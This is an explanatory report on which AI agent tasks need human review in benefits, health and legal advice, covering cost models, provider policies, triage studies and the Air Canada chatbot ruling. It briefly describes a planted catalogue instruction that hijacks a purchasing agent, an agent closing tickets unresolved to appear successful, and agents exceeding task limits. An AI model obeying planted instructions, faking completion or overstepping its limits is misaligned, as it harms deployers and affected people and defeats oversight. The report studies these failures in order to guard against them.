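# Which tasks AI agents can safely do without human review in benefits, health and safety

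## What acting without review means, and what makes a task high-stakes

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending a message, paying a bill, approving a claim or closing a file, as well as producing text for a person to use. The organisation that uses an agent (its deployer, as distinct from its developer) must decide which actions the agent may take alone and which a person must check first. Deployers usually start with the stakes of the task, meaning how bad an error would be for the person affected.

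If an agent that sends appointment reminders for a clinic gets a time wrong, a patient arrives early, or misses the visit and books another. If an agent that stops disability payments gets a case wrong, someone who cannot work loses an income, possibly for months, and has to persuade an office to restore it. Few people would pay a clerk to approve every reminder, but almost everyone would want a person to check before payments stop. Most real tasks fall somewhere between these two, so deciding which ones need review requires a clearer definition of "stakes".

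### Four ways to oversee an agent

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes agents as components, built on large language models, that plan a task and act toward an objective, often by calling tools. A large language model is a system trained on text that generates text, and a tool is a function that does something outside the model, such as looking up a record or issuing a payment. For oversight, an agent's actions matter more than its planning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues for separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. One model might predict that a claimant has recovered, recommend that payments end, decide that they will end, and end them, but a manager who was comfortable with the prediction has not thereby agreed to the other three steps.

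Under prior review, a person approves each action before it takes effect. Luo and Leon-Garcia build this into software as a checkpoint where the agent pauses until someone gives permission or supplies missing information. Under after-the-fact review, the action takes effect at once and a person checks it later. In a sampled audit, a person checks only a share of the actions after they take effect. With escalation only, the system sends a case to a person if the case meets a set condition or the system's confidence is low, and nobody reviews the rest.

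Strictly, an agent acts without review whenever its action takes effect before a person has looked at it. Only review beforehand fully prevents this. Review afterwards can shorten a harm that has already begun. A sampled audit does little for the individual, whose file probably falls outside the sample, but it lets the deployer estimate how often the agent is wrong. If 2% of files contain an error and the auditor recognises every one, an audit of 50 files has about a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and an audit of 150 files has about a 95% chance.

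A system that escalates only when it is unsure will not escalate when it is confidently wrong. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) therefore adds triggers that do not depend on the model's confidence alone, such as a legal source from the wrong jurisdiction or a conflict between two controlling sources.

### An older scale

Engineers were matching a system's autonomy to the consequences of its actions well before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. It distinguishes four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan had earlier drawn up with Verplank. At level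 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is prior review. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

Each function can have its own level of automation, so "should AI handle disability claims?" is too coarse a question. An agency could let an agent collect medical reports with a high level of automation and use a low level for deciding whether to stop payment. To set the level, Parasuraman and colleagues first considered how automation affects the people working with it, who may grow complacent or lose skill. They then considered how reliable the automation is and how harmful the outcomes of its decisions and actions could be. Much of the later debate about oversight uses these last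 two criteria.

### What raises the stakes

How harmful an outcome is depends on several factors, which a disability case helps to distinguish. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. A state agency sent him a questionnaire about his condition, gathered reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and then wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. Eldridge disputed this by letter. The agency confirmed its finding, the federal Social Security Administration accepted it, and the payments stopped. The Court rejected his argument that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

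The harm from losing a payment depends as much on the recipient's circumstances as on the amount. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the same court had required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare, because an eligible recipient might be left without the means to live while waiting for a decision. In Eldridge's case, the majority reasoned that disability recipients were likely to need the money less, because eligibility did not depend on financial need and other public aid was available. This was a generalisation about recipients as a group. Losing disability payments can harm a recipient with no other income about as much as losing welfare would.

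An action is properly reversible if reversing it restores the person's situation, and correcting the record may do much less than that. The agency owed full back payment to anyone who won on appeal, but the justices accepted as at least arguable that wrongly stopping Eldridge's benefits would harm him in a way that back payment could not repair.

The stakes also depend on how long an error goes unnoticed. A recipient notices a missing payment within weeks, but a person whom an agent wrongly leaves off a screening invitation list may never find out. Errors in a person's favour also last, because nobody complains about them. An overpayment can build up until the agency asks for the money back, which the Social Security Administration had the power to do, within limits. So approvals are safer than refusals in many settings, but they can still do harm.

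A single error can also affect many people. A clerk who misunderstands a rule misapplies it to one caseload, but an agent handling the whole programme would misapply it to everyone the rule covers. About 3.7 million people received disability assistance in the 1974 fiscal year, so if the rule covered 2% of them, the error would affect about 74,000 people.

Finally, it matters whether the person can contest the result. Eldridge could see a summary of the evidence and reply before his benefits stopped. Afterwards he could seek a fresh reconsideration, then a hearing, then review by the courts. An adverse decision (one that refuses, cuts, delays or reclaims something a person wants or has) gives that person a motive to object, but the motive is of little use if they receive no notice, or a notice without reasons. Several governments have turned considerations like these into official impact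 scales, but a deployer still needs a way to weigh them against the effort of checking.

### When prior review pays for itself

Suppose an agent makes an error with probability p, and an error does harm worth H in money. Without review, the expected loss on each action is p × H. Now add a reviewer who catches a share q of the errors, at a cost c for the reviewer's time and a cost d for the delay. The expected loss becomes (1 − q) × p × H, plus c + d. Prior review is the cheaper arrangement when

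p × q × H > c + d

Let p be 2%, q be 0.6 and c + d be $10. If an error does $50 of harm, review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $50 = $0.60 per action but costs $10, so the agent may as well act alone. If an error does $3,000 of harm, review saves $36, well above its cost. Review breaks even when an error does about $833 of harm.

Delay needs its own term because its effects vary so much between tasks. An appointment reminder is useless if it sits in a review queue until after the appointment. If a disability payment is stopped a day late, the agency at worst pays some money it did not owe.

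The reviewer's catch rate, q, matters just as much. If q drops from 0.6 to 0.1, perhaps through automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it), review of the $3,000 decision saves only $6, which is less than it costs. The rule also assumes that reviewers only remove errors, though in some experiments they introduce them too. A failed cost test doesn't justify letting the agent stop payments without review, because the inequality only compares using the agent with and without review. It omits the option of leaving the decision to people until someone finds a better form of review.

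Courts weigh similar factors without assigning numbers. To decide how much procedure Eldridge was owed, the U.S. Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. These correspond closely to H, to p and q, and to c + d. But the ruling gives limited support for letting an AI agent act alone, because the procedure that the majority found sufficient already had a physician and a trained lay evaluator assess each file and a federal examiner review their conclusion. The dispute was over whether to add a hearing. An agency that let an AI agent stop payments alone would remove reviews that the justices had counted among the existing safeguards.

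Sarker uses a related formula, in which decision risk equals impact multiplied by lack of confidence, R = I × (1 − C), with impact and confidence both on a scale from 0 to 1. A decision with impact 0.9 and confidence 0.99 then has the same risk, 0.009, as one with impact 0.1 and confidence 0.91. Sarker still treats the two differently, because his routing policy also sets a ceiling on impact, above which no decision qualifies for automation, however high the confidence. The cost rule has no such ceiling, so it allows unreviewed action at any stakes if p is small enough. Whether a ceiling is needed depends on how far the estimate of p can be trusted. Sarker tested his framework only on synthetic decisions, so it gives no evidence about where a ceiling should be set.

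### When errors spread

Errors that are tolerable individually can add up to a serious loss when an agent repeats them. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that may reorder supplies up to 50,000 rupees at a time. It reads a vendor's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and pays 20% above the market price, forty times before the monthly review. At the spending limit, each order wastes about 8,300 rupees, which would pass a test of stakes that looked at one order at a time, but the forty together waste about 333,000.

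To capture this they let the harm of an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Write a for that share, c for the cost of reviewing one action, h for the expected harm of one unreviewed action taken alone (p × H in the earlier notation) and β for the strength of the spread. The average cost per action is

T(a) = (1 − a)c + a·h(1 + βa)

Raising a slightly saves c in review, adds h in harm and adds a further 2βah through spreading. The best point is where these balance, so that −c + h + 2βah = 0, which gives

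a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

The deployer should review nothing if the formula gives more than 1, and everything if it gives less than 0. With β = 1.5, partial review is best when h is between c/4 and c. In the table, p stays at 2% and c is $10, which covers both review and delay.

| Harm of one error (H) | Expected harm (h) | Best share left unreviewed (a*) | Cost per action at that share | Cost if a person reviews everything | Cost if nobody reviews anything |
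|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1 | 1 | $2.50 | $10 | $2.50 |
| $150 | $3 | 0.78 | $7.28 | $10 | $7.50 |
| $400 | $8 | 0.08 | $9.92 | $10 | $20 |
| $3,000 | $60 | 0 | $10 | $10 | $150 |

The two middle rows match cases that Darapaneni and colleagues plot, where h/c is 0.30 and 0.8. (They describe the lower ratio as "a third", but a third would give an optimum of 0.67, and their printed optimum of 0.78 requires 0.30.) At $400 of harm, a deployer that reviews everything overspends by eight cents an action, while one that reviews nothing pays double. At $150, reviewing nothing is the smaller mistake and costs only 22 cents more than the best mix. A deployer unsure which row it is in should therefore lean toward review, because losses from reviewing too little grow much faster than losses from reviewing too much.

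The formula assumes that a reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer instead catches a share q, and the missed errors do not spread, the best unreviewed share becomes (c − qh) / (2βh). With q at 0.6, it rises from 0.78 to 0.91 in the $150 case and from 0.08 to 0.22 in the $400 case. As before, less review is worth paying for when the review is poor.

Darapaneni and colleagues call their model conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters in a real deployment. The value of β is illustrative, so the shares in the table should not guide staffing decisions. The shape of the curve is more reliable, assuming that unreviewed errors lead to more errors.

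### What the arithmetic leaves out

Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. Three missed payments can be, an eviction that follows is harder to value, and a missed cancer or the experience of having to prove to an office that one is still ill can hardly be valued at all. A deployer can choose a very large H for such cases, but the formula's result then only reflects the judgement made in choosing H. Sometimes the law limits unreviewed decisions before any such calculation. Darapaneni and colleagues hold that for certain decisions the unreviewed share must be zero whatever the cost. Their example is decisions with legal effect on a person under Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which concerns solely automated decisions, meaning those made with no meaningful human involvement.

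The probability of error is often unknown, and the rule is most sensitive to it when the stakes are high. If q is 0.6 and review costs $10, the highest acceptable error rate is about 33% when the harm is $50 and about 0.56% when the harm is $3,000. To show with 95% confidence that an agent stays below the lower rate, an auditor would need to check roughly 540 randomly chosen files, find no errors, and judge every file correctly. Some errors also don't look like errors in the log. Darapaneni and colleagues mention an agent that is instructed to resolve tickets quickly and closes them unresolved, which anyone counting closed tickets would record as a success.

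Averages also hide how errors cluster. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 files a year and p is 2%. If the errors are independent, about 200 people are harmed each year, and an appeals office can plan for them. If there is instead a 2% chance that the agent has misread a rule governing every file, usually nobody is harmed, but occasionally all 10,000 people are. The expected number is 200 either way, so the cost rule treats the two situations alike, even though they are different for the appeals office and the people affected. When errors cluster this way, even a small early audit is very valuable, because an auditor can find the fault in the first few files.

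H also depends on whose losses are counted. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and Darapaneni and colleagues point out that it weakens the incentive to prevent the harm. If only $200 of the loss from the $3,000 error reaches the deployer, in complaints and corrections, then reviewing a decision saves the deployer $2.40 and costs it $10, so it stops reviewing. Its arithmetic is correct but leaves out the other $2,800, which falls on someone who had no say in the arrangement and may not know that an agent made the decision.

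Even a deployer that accounts for every loss may not have enough reviewers. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of live face recognition at Indian railway stations, which serve about 22 million passengers a day. A false-match rate of only one in a thousand would produce about 22,000 false alerts a day, each needing a person to review it. With too few reviewers, "prior review" would mean that alerts wait in a queue or that someone clicks through them without checking properly.

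### How reliable agents are in late 2026

AI agents' ability to work for long periods has improved faster than their reliability. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour run by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and workflows lasting several days by Anthropic's Claude Code, but they also call agents "stochastic and imperfect". A common measure is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task an agent can complete with a given chance of success, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon at 80% reliability is much shorter than the one at 50%, and headline figures for the longest tasks an agent can manage usually describe work that it fails half the time.

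Even an 80% success rate means a 20% error rate, ten times the rate in the worked example. At that rate, the harm at which prior review starts to pay falls from $833 to about $83. This result does not transfer directly to benefits or clinic work, because the measure comes largely from long software tasks. An agent that fails a fifth of those may well send reminders almost perfectly, so a deployer has to measure p on its own files.

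Limiting an agent to certain tasks works only if the agent stays within them, and in several incidents during 2026 agents did not. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose putting the limits in separate software between the agent and its tools, so that the boundary holds "without relying on any individual agent's self-restraint". An agent that sends reminders would then be unable to reach the payment system, whatever it generated. Their prototype demonstrates some of the core mechanisms, but it does not show that such a boundary holds in a working benefits office.

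## Health and benefits advice from chatbots: where their providers draw the line

Separate software can keep an agent out of a payment system, but it does little to prevent harm when people act on the agent's answers. If a chatbot wrongly advises someone to stop taking a medicine, the reader carries out the advice, usually at home with nobody checking. Prior review therefore requires a qualified person to read the answer before the user does, a step that is missing when a chatbot answers the public directly.

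A wrong answer to a low-stakes question, such as when an office opens or which form to use for a change of address, wastes a little of the user's time. High-stakes advice, such as whether to stop a medicine or whether moving in with a partner ends a benefit, can harm the user's health or make them lose their income or home if it is wrong. For example, someone wrongly told that they can keep a benefit after moving in with a partner could owe a year of overpayments.

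### One question from three people

The answer to "I feel fine now. Can I stop taking my tablets?" depends on the tablets. Someone taking antihistamines for hay fever can stop once the pollen season is over, and an error would at worst lead to some sneezing. Stopping antidepressants suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and the illness may return. Stopping steroids suddenly after taking them for a year can be fatal, because the body may no longer make enough cortisol of its own.

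All three people might type the same words. The chatbot may not learn which tablets they mean until the second or third message, or may never learn, because the person doesn't know it matters. A deployer that sorts conversations by topic or opening message will therefore classify some dangerous ones as harmless. The system has to reassess the stakes after every message, and for a question like this one it should ask what the tablets are before answering.

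### What the providers require

The companies that supply the underlying models set conditions on their use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that took effect on 12 November 2026, requires human review from close to the point where the tablets question becomes dangerous. General information needs no review unless it is applied to the individual's circumstances. A chatbot may explain how steroids work, but telling the person who asked whether to stop taking theirs is a "High-risk AI Recommendation". A qualified person with authority to change the answer must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The reviewer needs a licence if the law requires one for that kind of work, and remains responsible for the answer. The deployer must also tell the recipient that AI produced it.

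Anthropic lists eleven high-risk areas, including decisions on eligibility for public benefits and advice on a person's legal rights and obligations, which seems to cover the question about the partner. The company's earlier *Usage policy update* applied the requirements only to output that reaches consumers, but the current text drops that limit.

Some decisions are exempt from human review because they are entirely in the recipient's favor. Where the law permits, a deployer may let the model grant or continue a public benefit, pay an insurance claim or approve care that a clinician has ordered. Reduced amounts and approvals with conditions still need review. The exemption is based on the distinction between approvals and adverse decisions, but it doesn't account for overpayments that the recipient later has to repay.

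OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the wording effective from 20 November, prohibit building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The previous wording, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, prohibited providing such advice in general. Under the new wording, a clinic that puts an unsupervised medical chatbot on its website is probably in breach, while a patient who asks ChatGPT about their own tablets is not. Anthropic's text is less clear about a patient who asks its Claude model directly, because the patient is then both the user and the recipient, which leaves nobody to review the advice.

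The other prohibition covers "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, insurance, law and essential government services. A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* had "decisions" where the new text has "actions", and OpenAI now specifies that actions include transactions and submissions. The change matters for agents because filing a benefits form on someone's behalf is a submission that may affect the person's income, even if the agent has arguably decided nothing.

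Microsoft and Salesforce, which sell agents to businesses, offer guidance on choosing tasks. Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* bases the choice on how repeatable a task is, what happens if the output is wrong, how easily someone would spot a mistake, and how much speed matters. Routine reminders can go out automatically, with people monitoring "as needed", but budget approvals and external messages that carry legal risk should stay with people. If a task is too urgent to review, Microsoft suggests having a person lead it. The cost rule for prior review did not include this option.

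Salesforce's *Considering an AI Agent?*, an undated company article, advises against using agents to treat patients, give medical advice, or determine who is eligible for care or social benefits. It says an insurer's agent might recommend an outcome but shouldn't deny care. "99.9% accuracy doesn't work in this industry," says Kaitlyn Castañeira Gizzi, a product marketing director at the company. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, OpenAI has said that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask a health question each week. If 99.9% of those people received correct answers, 200,000 people a week would still receive a wrong one.

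### How far the rules can be enforced

The Microsoft and Salesforce pages are advice, so customers break no rule by ignoring them, but the OpenAI and Anthropic policies bind customers by contract. Anthropic monitors use and can warn a customer, slow its access or end it. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it hears appeals. Both companies can detect a forbidden request more easily than they can detect that a reviewer is missing, because a provider can see its model's answer but usually can't see whether a nurse read it before the patient did. OpenAI leaves "appropriate involvement" undefined, so a deployer could do very little and still claim to comply.

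A patient who receives bad advice from a clinic's chatbot is usually not a party to the clinic's contract with the model's provider, so can't use it to insist on a review. The terms do more to protect the provider, and Bloomberg Government describes how such clauses shift liability towards users. A court or tribunal may still have to decide who pays, as one did for Air Canada's chatbot. The intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), warns that a company running a chatbot on Claude may also be at risk from its own customers' behaviour.

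The policies also govern only customers' use of the models, and providers decide what their own products do. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that gives health guidance and suggests how urgently to see a clinician, without a clinician reviewing its answers. A company building something similar on OpenAI's models would have to work out whether the policy required it to involve a licensed professional. OpenAI could argue that a suggestion about urgency is not advice that requires a licence, but the clause in its policy does not settle this.

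Review is much more common inside health care. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and other users in the United States between August and December 2025. They found that systems sold as autonomous agents worked under near-total human oversight because of safety, regulation and liability. A sample of 20 can't show how common the exceptions are, but it suggests that people check AI most closely where a professional is already present, and hardly at all when a member of the public uses it alone on a phone.

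Illinois has put a similar limit into law. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but not to make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The Act targets services offered as therapy, so it may not cover a general chatbot that someone happens to confide in.

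### Can chatbots recognise an emergency?

The most prominent test so far concerns triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They produced 960 prompts by varying the patient's race and sex, whether the prompt included a misleading remark (for example, that a friend had said it was nothing serious) and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Three physicians set the correct answer on a four-step scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5-mini thinking, a smaller OpenAI model.

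In clear emergencies the system under-rated the urgency in 33 of 64 answers (52%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. News reports widely repeated that figure, which covers only two conditions. The system under-rated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It made no such error in 128 answers in a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, which brings the rate across all six conditions to 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the system misses emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the conditions. The asthma result is still alarming on its own. The system recommended waiting even though its explanations included the rising carbon dioxide that signals failing breathing.

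The test also bears on the tablets question, where the obvious remedy was to ask for more information. Adding objective findings raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly because the system stopped sending people with minor complaints to a doctor. In the emergencies, the system underrated the danger in 15 of 32 answers without the findings and 18 of 32 with them, a difference small enough to be chance. A chatbot that asks a good follow-up question doesn't necessarily judge the danger better once it has the answer.

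Escalation was unreliable too. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs people to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with prompts about a patient who described thoughts of an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt contained only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the prompt also included normal blood results, which don't make such a patient any safer. Only four of the 14 versions of seven such scenarios triggered the banner.

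OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect typical use and that it keeps updating the model, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*. The objection about typical use has some support. The researchers made the system choose one of four letters, whereas a normal reply might be "see a doctor tomorrow, but go to hospital now if you can't finish a sentence". *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that, in tests of five frontier models, the answer format alone could move a model's result on a single case between 0% and 100%.

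However, in the same paper's closer replication of the original study, letting the models answer in free text slightly lowered their scores. They did best when they read a naturally worded message and then had to pick a category. Much of the apparent weakness of free text arose when another model converted the prose back into a category for scoring. Patients have to do something similar when they read several hedged paragraphs and decide whether to call an ambulance, so the difficulty isn't purely an artefact of the test.

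Newer models look better, but not safe enough to work alone. In June 2026 OpenAI said that, in its own evaluations, GPT-5.5 Instant, the free default model in ChatGPT, performed comparably to its frontier models on health questions (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). A blinded comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three models on patients' respiratory questions. GPT-5.5 rated urgency correctly most often, but all three models underestimated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk scenarios. The paper recommends against letting such models decide emergency triage, medication changes or oxygen adjustments independently.

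### What people do with the answers

All of these tests score the model's text, but a correct answer may still not help the person reading it. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, a randomised study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), found that people under-report their symptoms and misapply even correct advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* describes another randomised trial, in which participants judged how urgent a case was, consulted either ChatGPT or Ada (a dedicated symptom checker), and judged again. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

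| Type of case | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 54.2 |
| Emergency | 63.6 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 90.9 |
| Non-emergency | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Self-care | 13.1 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.1 |

ChatGPT made no difference overall. Participants who used it recognised more emergencies, but not significantly more, and became significantly worse at recognising when someone could safely stay at home. Ada helped, but less than it could have if participants had followed its good advice more often. When participants started with a wrong judgement and Ada gave the right one, they changed their minds in only 37% of cases. When they started with the right judgement and Ada was wrong, they kept their own in 72% of cases. Users are therefore a partial check on bad advice, but they also reject much of the good advice.

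### Two public services

New York City opened its MyCity chatbot to business owners in October 2023. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation, reported that the chatbot was giving answers that would lead owners to break the law, such as that an employer could keep part of workers' tips or that a landlord could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. An owner who followed such advice might eventually be fined, but the immediate loss would fall on a worker or tenant who never saw the conversation. The city kept the chatbot online and relied on warnings to users to check its answers, which did not protect those workers and tenants. In January 2026 The Markup reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down.

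Citizens Advice, a British network of charities that gives free help with benefits, debt and housing, took a more cautious approach with Caddy, a tool that the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built with local Citizens Advice offices. An adviser helping a client types in a question, and Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources such as the government's website. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft before the adviser uses it. After piloting Caddy, the Incubator published the code so that other organisations could adapt it.

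Caddy is a fairly pure example of prior review. It suits the question about the partner well because the adviser can ask what the client receives and who pays the rent, and the supervisor may notice if nobody asked. Advisers already took hard questions to supervisors, so the tool speeds up an existing check. But the number of advisers and supervisors limits how many people it can help, and many people who ask ChatGPT such questions don't have access to either.

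### When the alternative is no advice

The best reply to the caution above is that some people don't have the option of seeing a physician, such as someone who can't afford a doctor or who wakes with chest pain in a town with no night clinic. If a rule requires a licensed reviewer, they effectively get no answer. The fair comparison is between the chatbot's advice and whatever they would have done without it.

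That comparison can be written down. Among people with a real emergency, let g be the share who would go to hospital with no advice, s the share whom the chatbot would send there, and f the share who follow its advice whatever it is. With the chatbot, f × s + (1 − f) × g go to hospital, so the change is

f × (s − g)

The chatbot helps if s is larger than g, and f only affects by how much. Suppose half of people follow the advice, and take g as 68%, roughly the share of emergencies that participants in the ChatGPT trial recognised unaided. If the chatbot sends 48% to hospital, as in the two conditions that gave ChatGPT Health trouble, 10 fewer people in every hundred go. If it sends everyone, as in the textbook emergencies, 16 more go. Now take people who tend to stay at home because care is expensive or far away, and let g be 30%. Even the poor performance then sends 9 more people in every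 hundred to hospital. (These figures come from different sets of cases, so they show how the comparison works and don't estimate real effects.)

The same chatbot could therefore harm people with good access to care and help people without it. The second group may gain less than the formula suggests, because whatever keeps them from getting care, such as the cost, may also stop them following the advice. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added obstacles such as a lack of insurance or transport to the prompts, the urgency of ChatGPT Health's recommendations did not change significantly, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

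The existing alternatives to chatbots also make mistakes, even official, rule-based ones. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to hospital. The NHS checker sent four and recommended a call with a nurse for the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. Five cases are too few to show that the chatbots are reliable, because a chatbot that missed 45% of emergencies would still have about a 5% chance of getting all five right.

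The argument is weaker for the steroid tablets. Someone who gets no advice will probably keep taking them, which is usually the safe course, so a chatbot that wrongly says they can stop creates a danger that silence would not. The case for answering without review is strongest when the answer prompts people to seek care or apply for help they would otherwise have missed, and much weaker when it tells them to stop a treatment, stay at home or leave a new partner off their benefit claim. Even with this division, a chatbot would still have to recognise which answers are dangerous, and it may do so too late.

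The line is harder to draw for therapy. A person on a long waiting list may have nobody to talk to tonight, and the Illinois Act doesn't let companies offer AI therapy as a stopgap. Yet *Large language models for late-life depression*, a blinded test of three chatbots, found a complete response to a crisis in only 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. A test of written answers can't measure whether an incomplete response is better than none for someone alone at night. That would take a trial comparing people who have the chatbot with people who have only the waiting list.

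## Air Canada's chatbot: who pays when an automated answer is wrong

People who act on a chatbot's wrong answer have often lost money before anyone notices the mistake. A company that has to repay those losses has its own reason to check its chatbot's answers. The best-known ruling on whether a company must repay came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal, in a dispute over less than C$900.

### The bereavement fare

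Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the family (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers, 2024). According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

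Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt filed a claim for C$880 with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer.

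Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible.

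Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The airline owed a duty because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers rejected the defence that the right answer was one click away, because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another or to check them against each other. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing the fare would be full price.

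The case settled less than it might have because Air Canada offered so little evidence. The airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers did not say how much testing or review would have counted as reasonable care. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so that defence failed for lack of proof, but it might work better for a company that submits its disclaimer as evidence.

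Rivers awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. On Rivers's own figures, the damages should have been C$20 higher. The two ticket prices in the ruling add up to C$1,640.36, but he used C$1,630.36, and he also overstated the discounted price of the outbound flight by C$10.

### How much the ruling counts for

The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the Government of British Columbia's page on the *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act*. The winner can enforce the tribunal's order through the Provincial Court, but the reasoning behind it does not bind judges or later tribunal members. A judge can exempt a claim from the tribunal's process if the issue is important enough for a court to decide it and "establish a precedent", according to the Provincial Court of British Columbia, but Moffatt's claim stayed with the tribunal.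 The law academic Steve Hedley, in the mailing-list post *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it "a low-level decision" and its analysis rather superficial. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, describes the decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools.

In June 2026 a German court took a similar view of Google. Two publishers had sued because AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, falsely described their businesses as scams. According to Kumari's *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users should check them. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) relates the case to an old distinction between phone companies, which are not liable for what callers say, and newspapers,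 which are liable for what they print.

Both rulings concern statements. There seems to be no comparable ruling yet on an agent that took an action, such as cancelling a booking or closing a benefit file. Courts seem likely to hold deployers at least as responsible for actions as for answers, since the customer may have no chance to check an action.

### Why liability should make a deployer careful

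In the earlier example, a deployer that bore only $200 of a $3,000 error had no reason to pay for a $10 review. If the law makes it repay the whole loss, the review saves it $36 per decision, and it will review out of self-interest. More generally, if a share k of the loss reaches the deployer, it gains from prior review when

k × p × q × H > c + d

At the earlier values (p = 2%, q = 0.6 and c + d = $10), k has to exceed about 28%. Liability can therefore work even if deployers escape much of it. It also means a regulator doesn't have to list which tasks need review, because the deployer, who knows the costs, has to work that out.

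An airline may choose a precaution other than reviewing each chatbot answer before it is sent. If 2% of the answers are wrong and each error costs the airline as much as Moffatt's did, reviewing every answer would save about C$9.74 per answer, slightly less than the cost of a C$10 review. Correcting the bereavement answer once, for every customer who asks, would cost far less.

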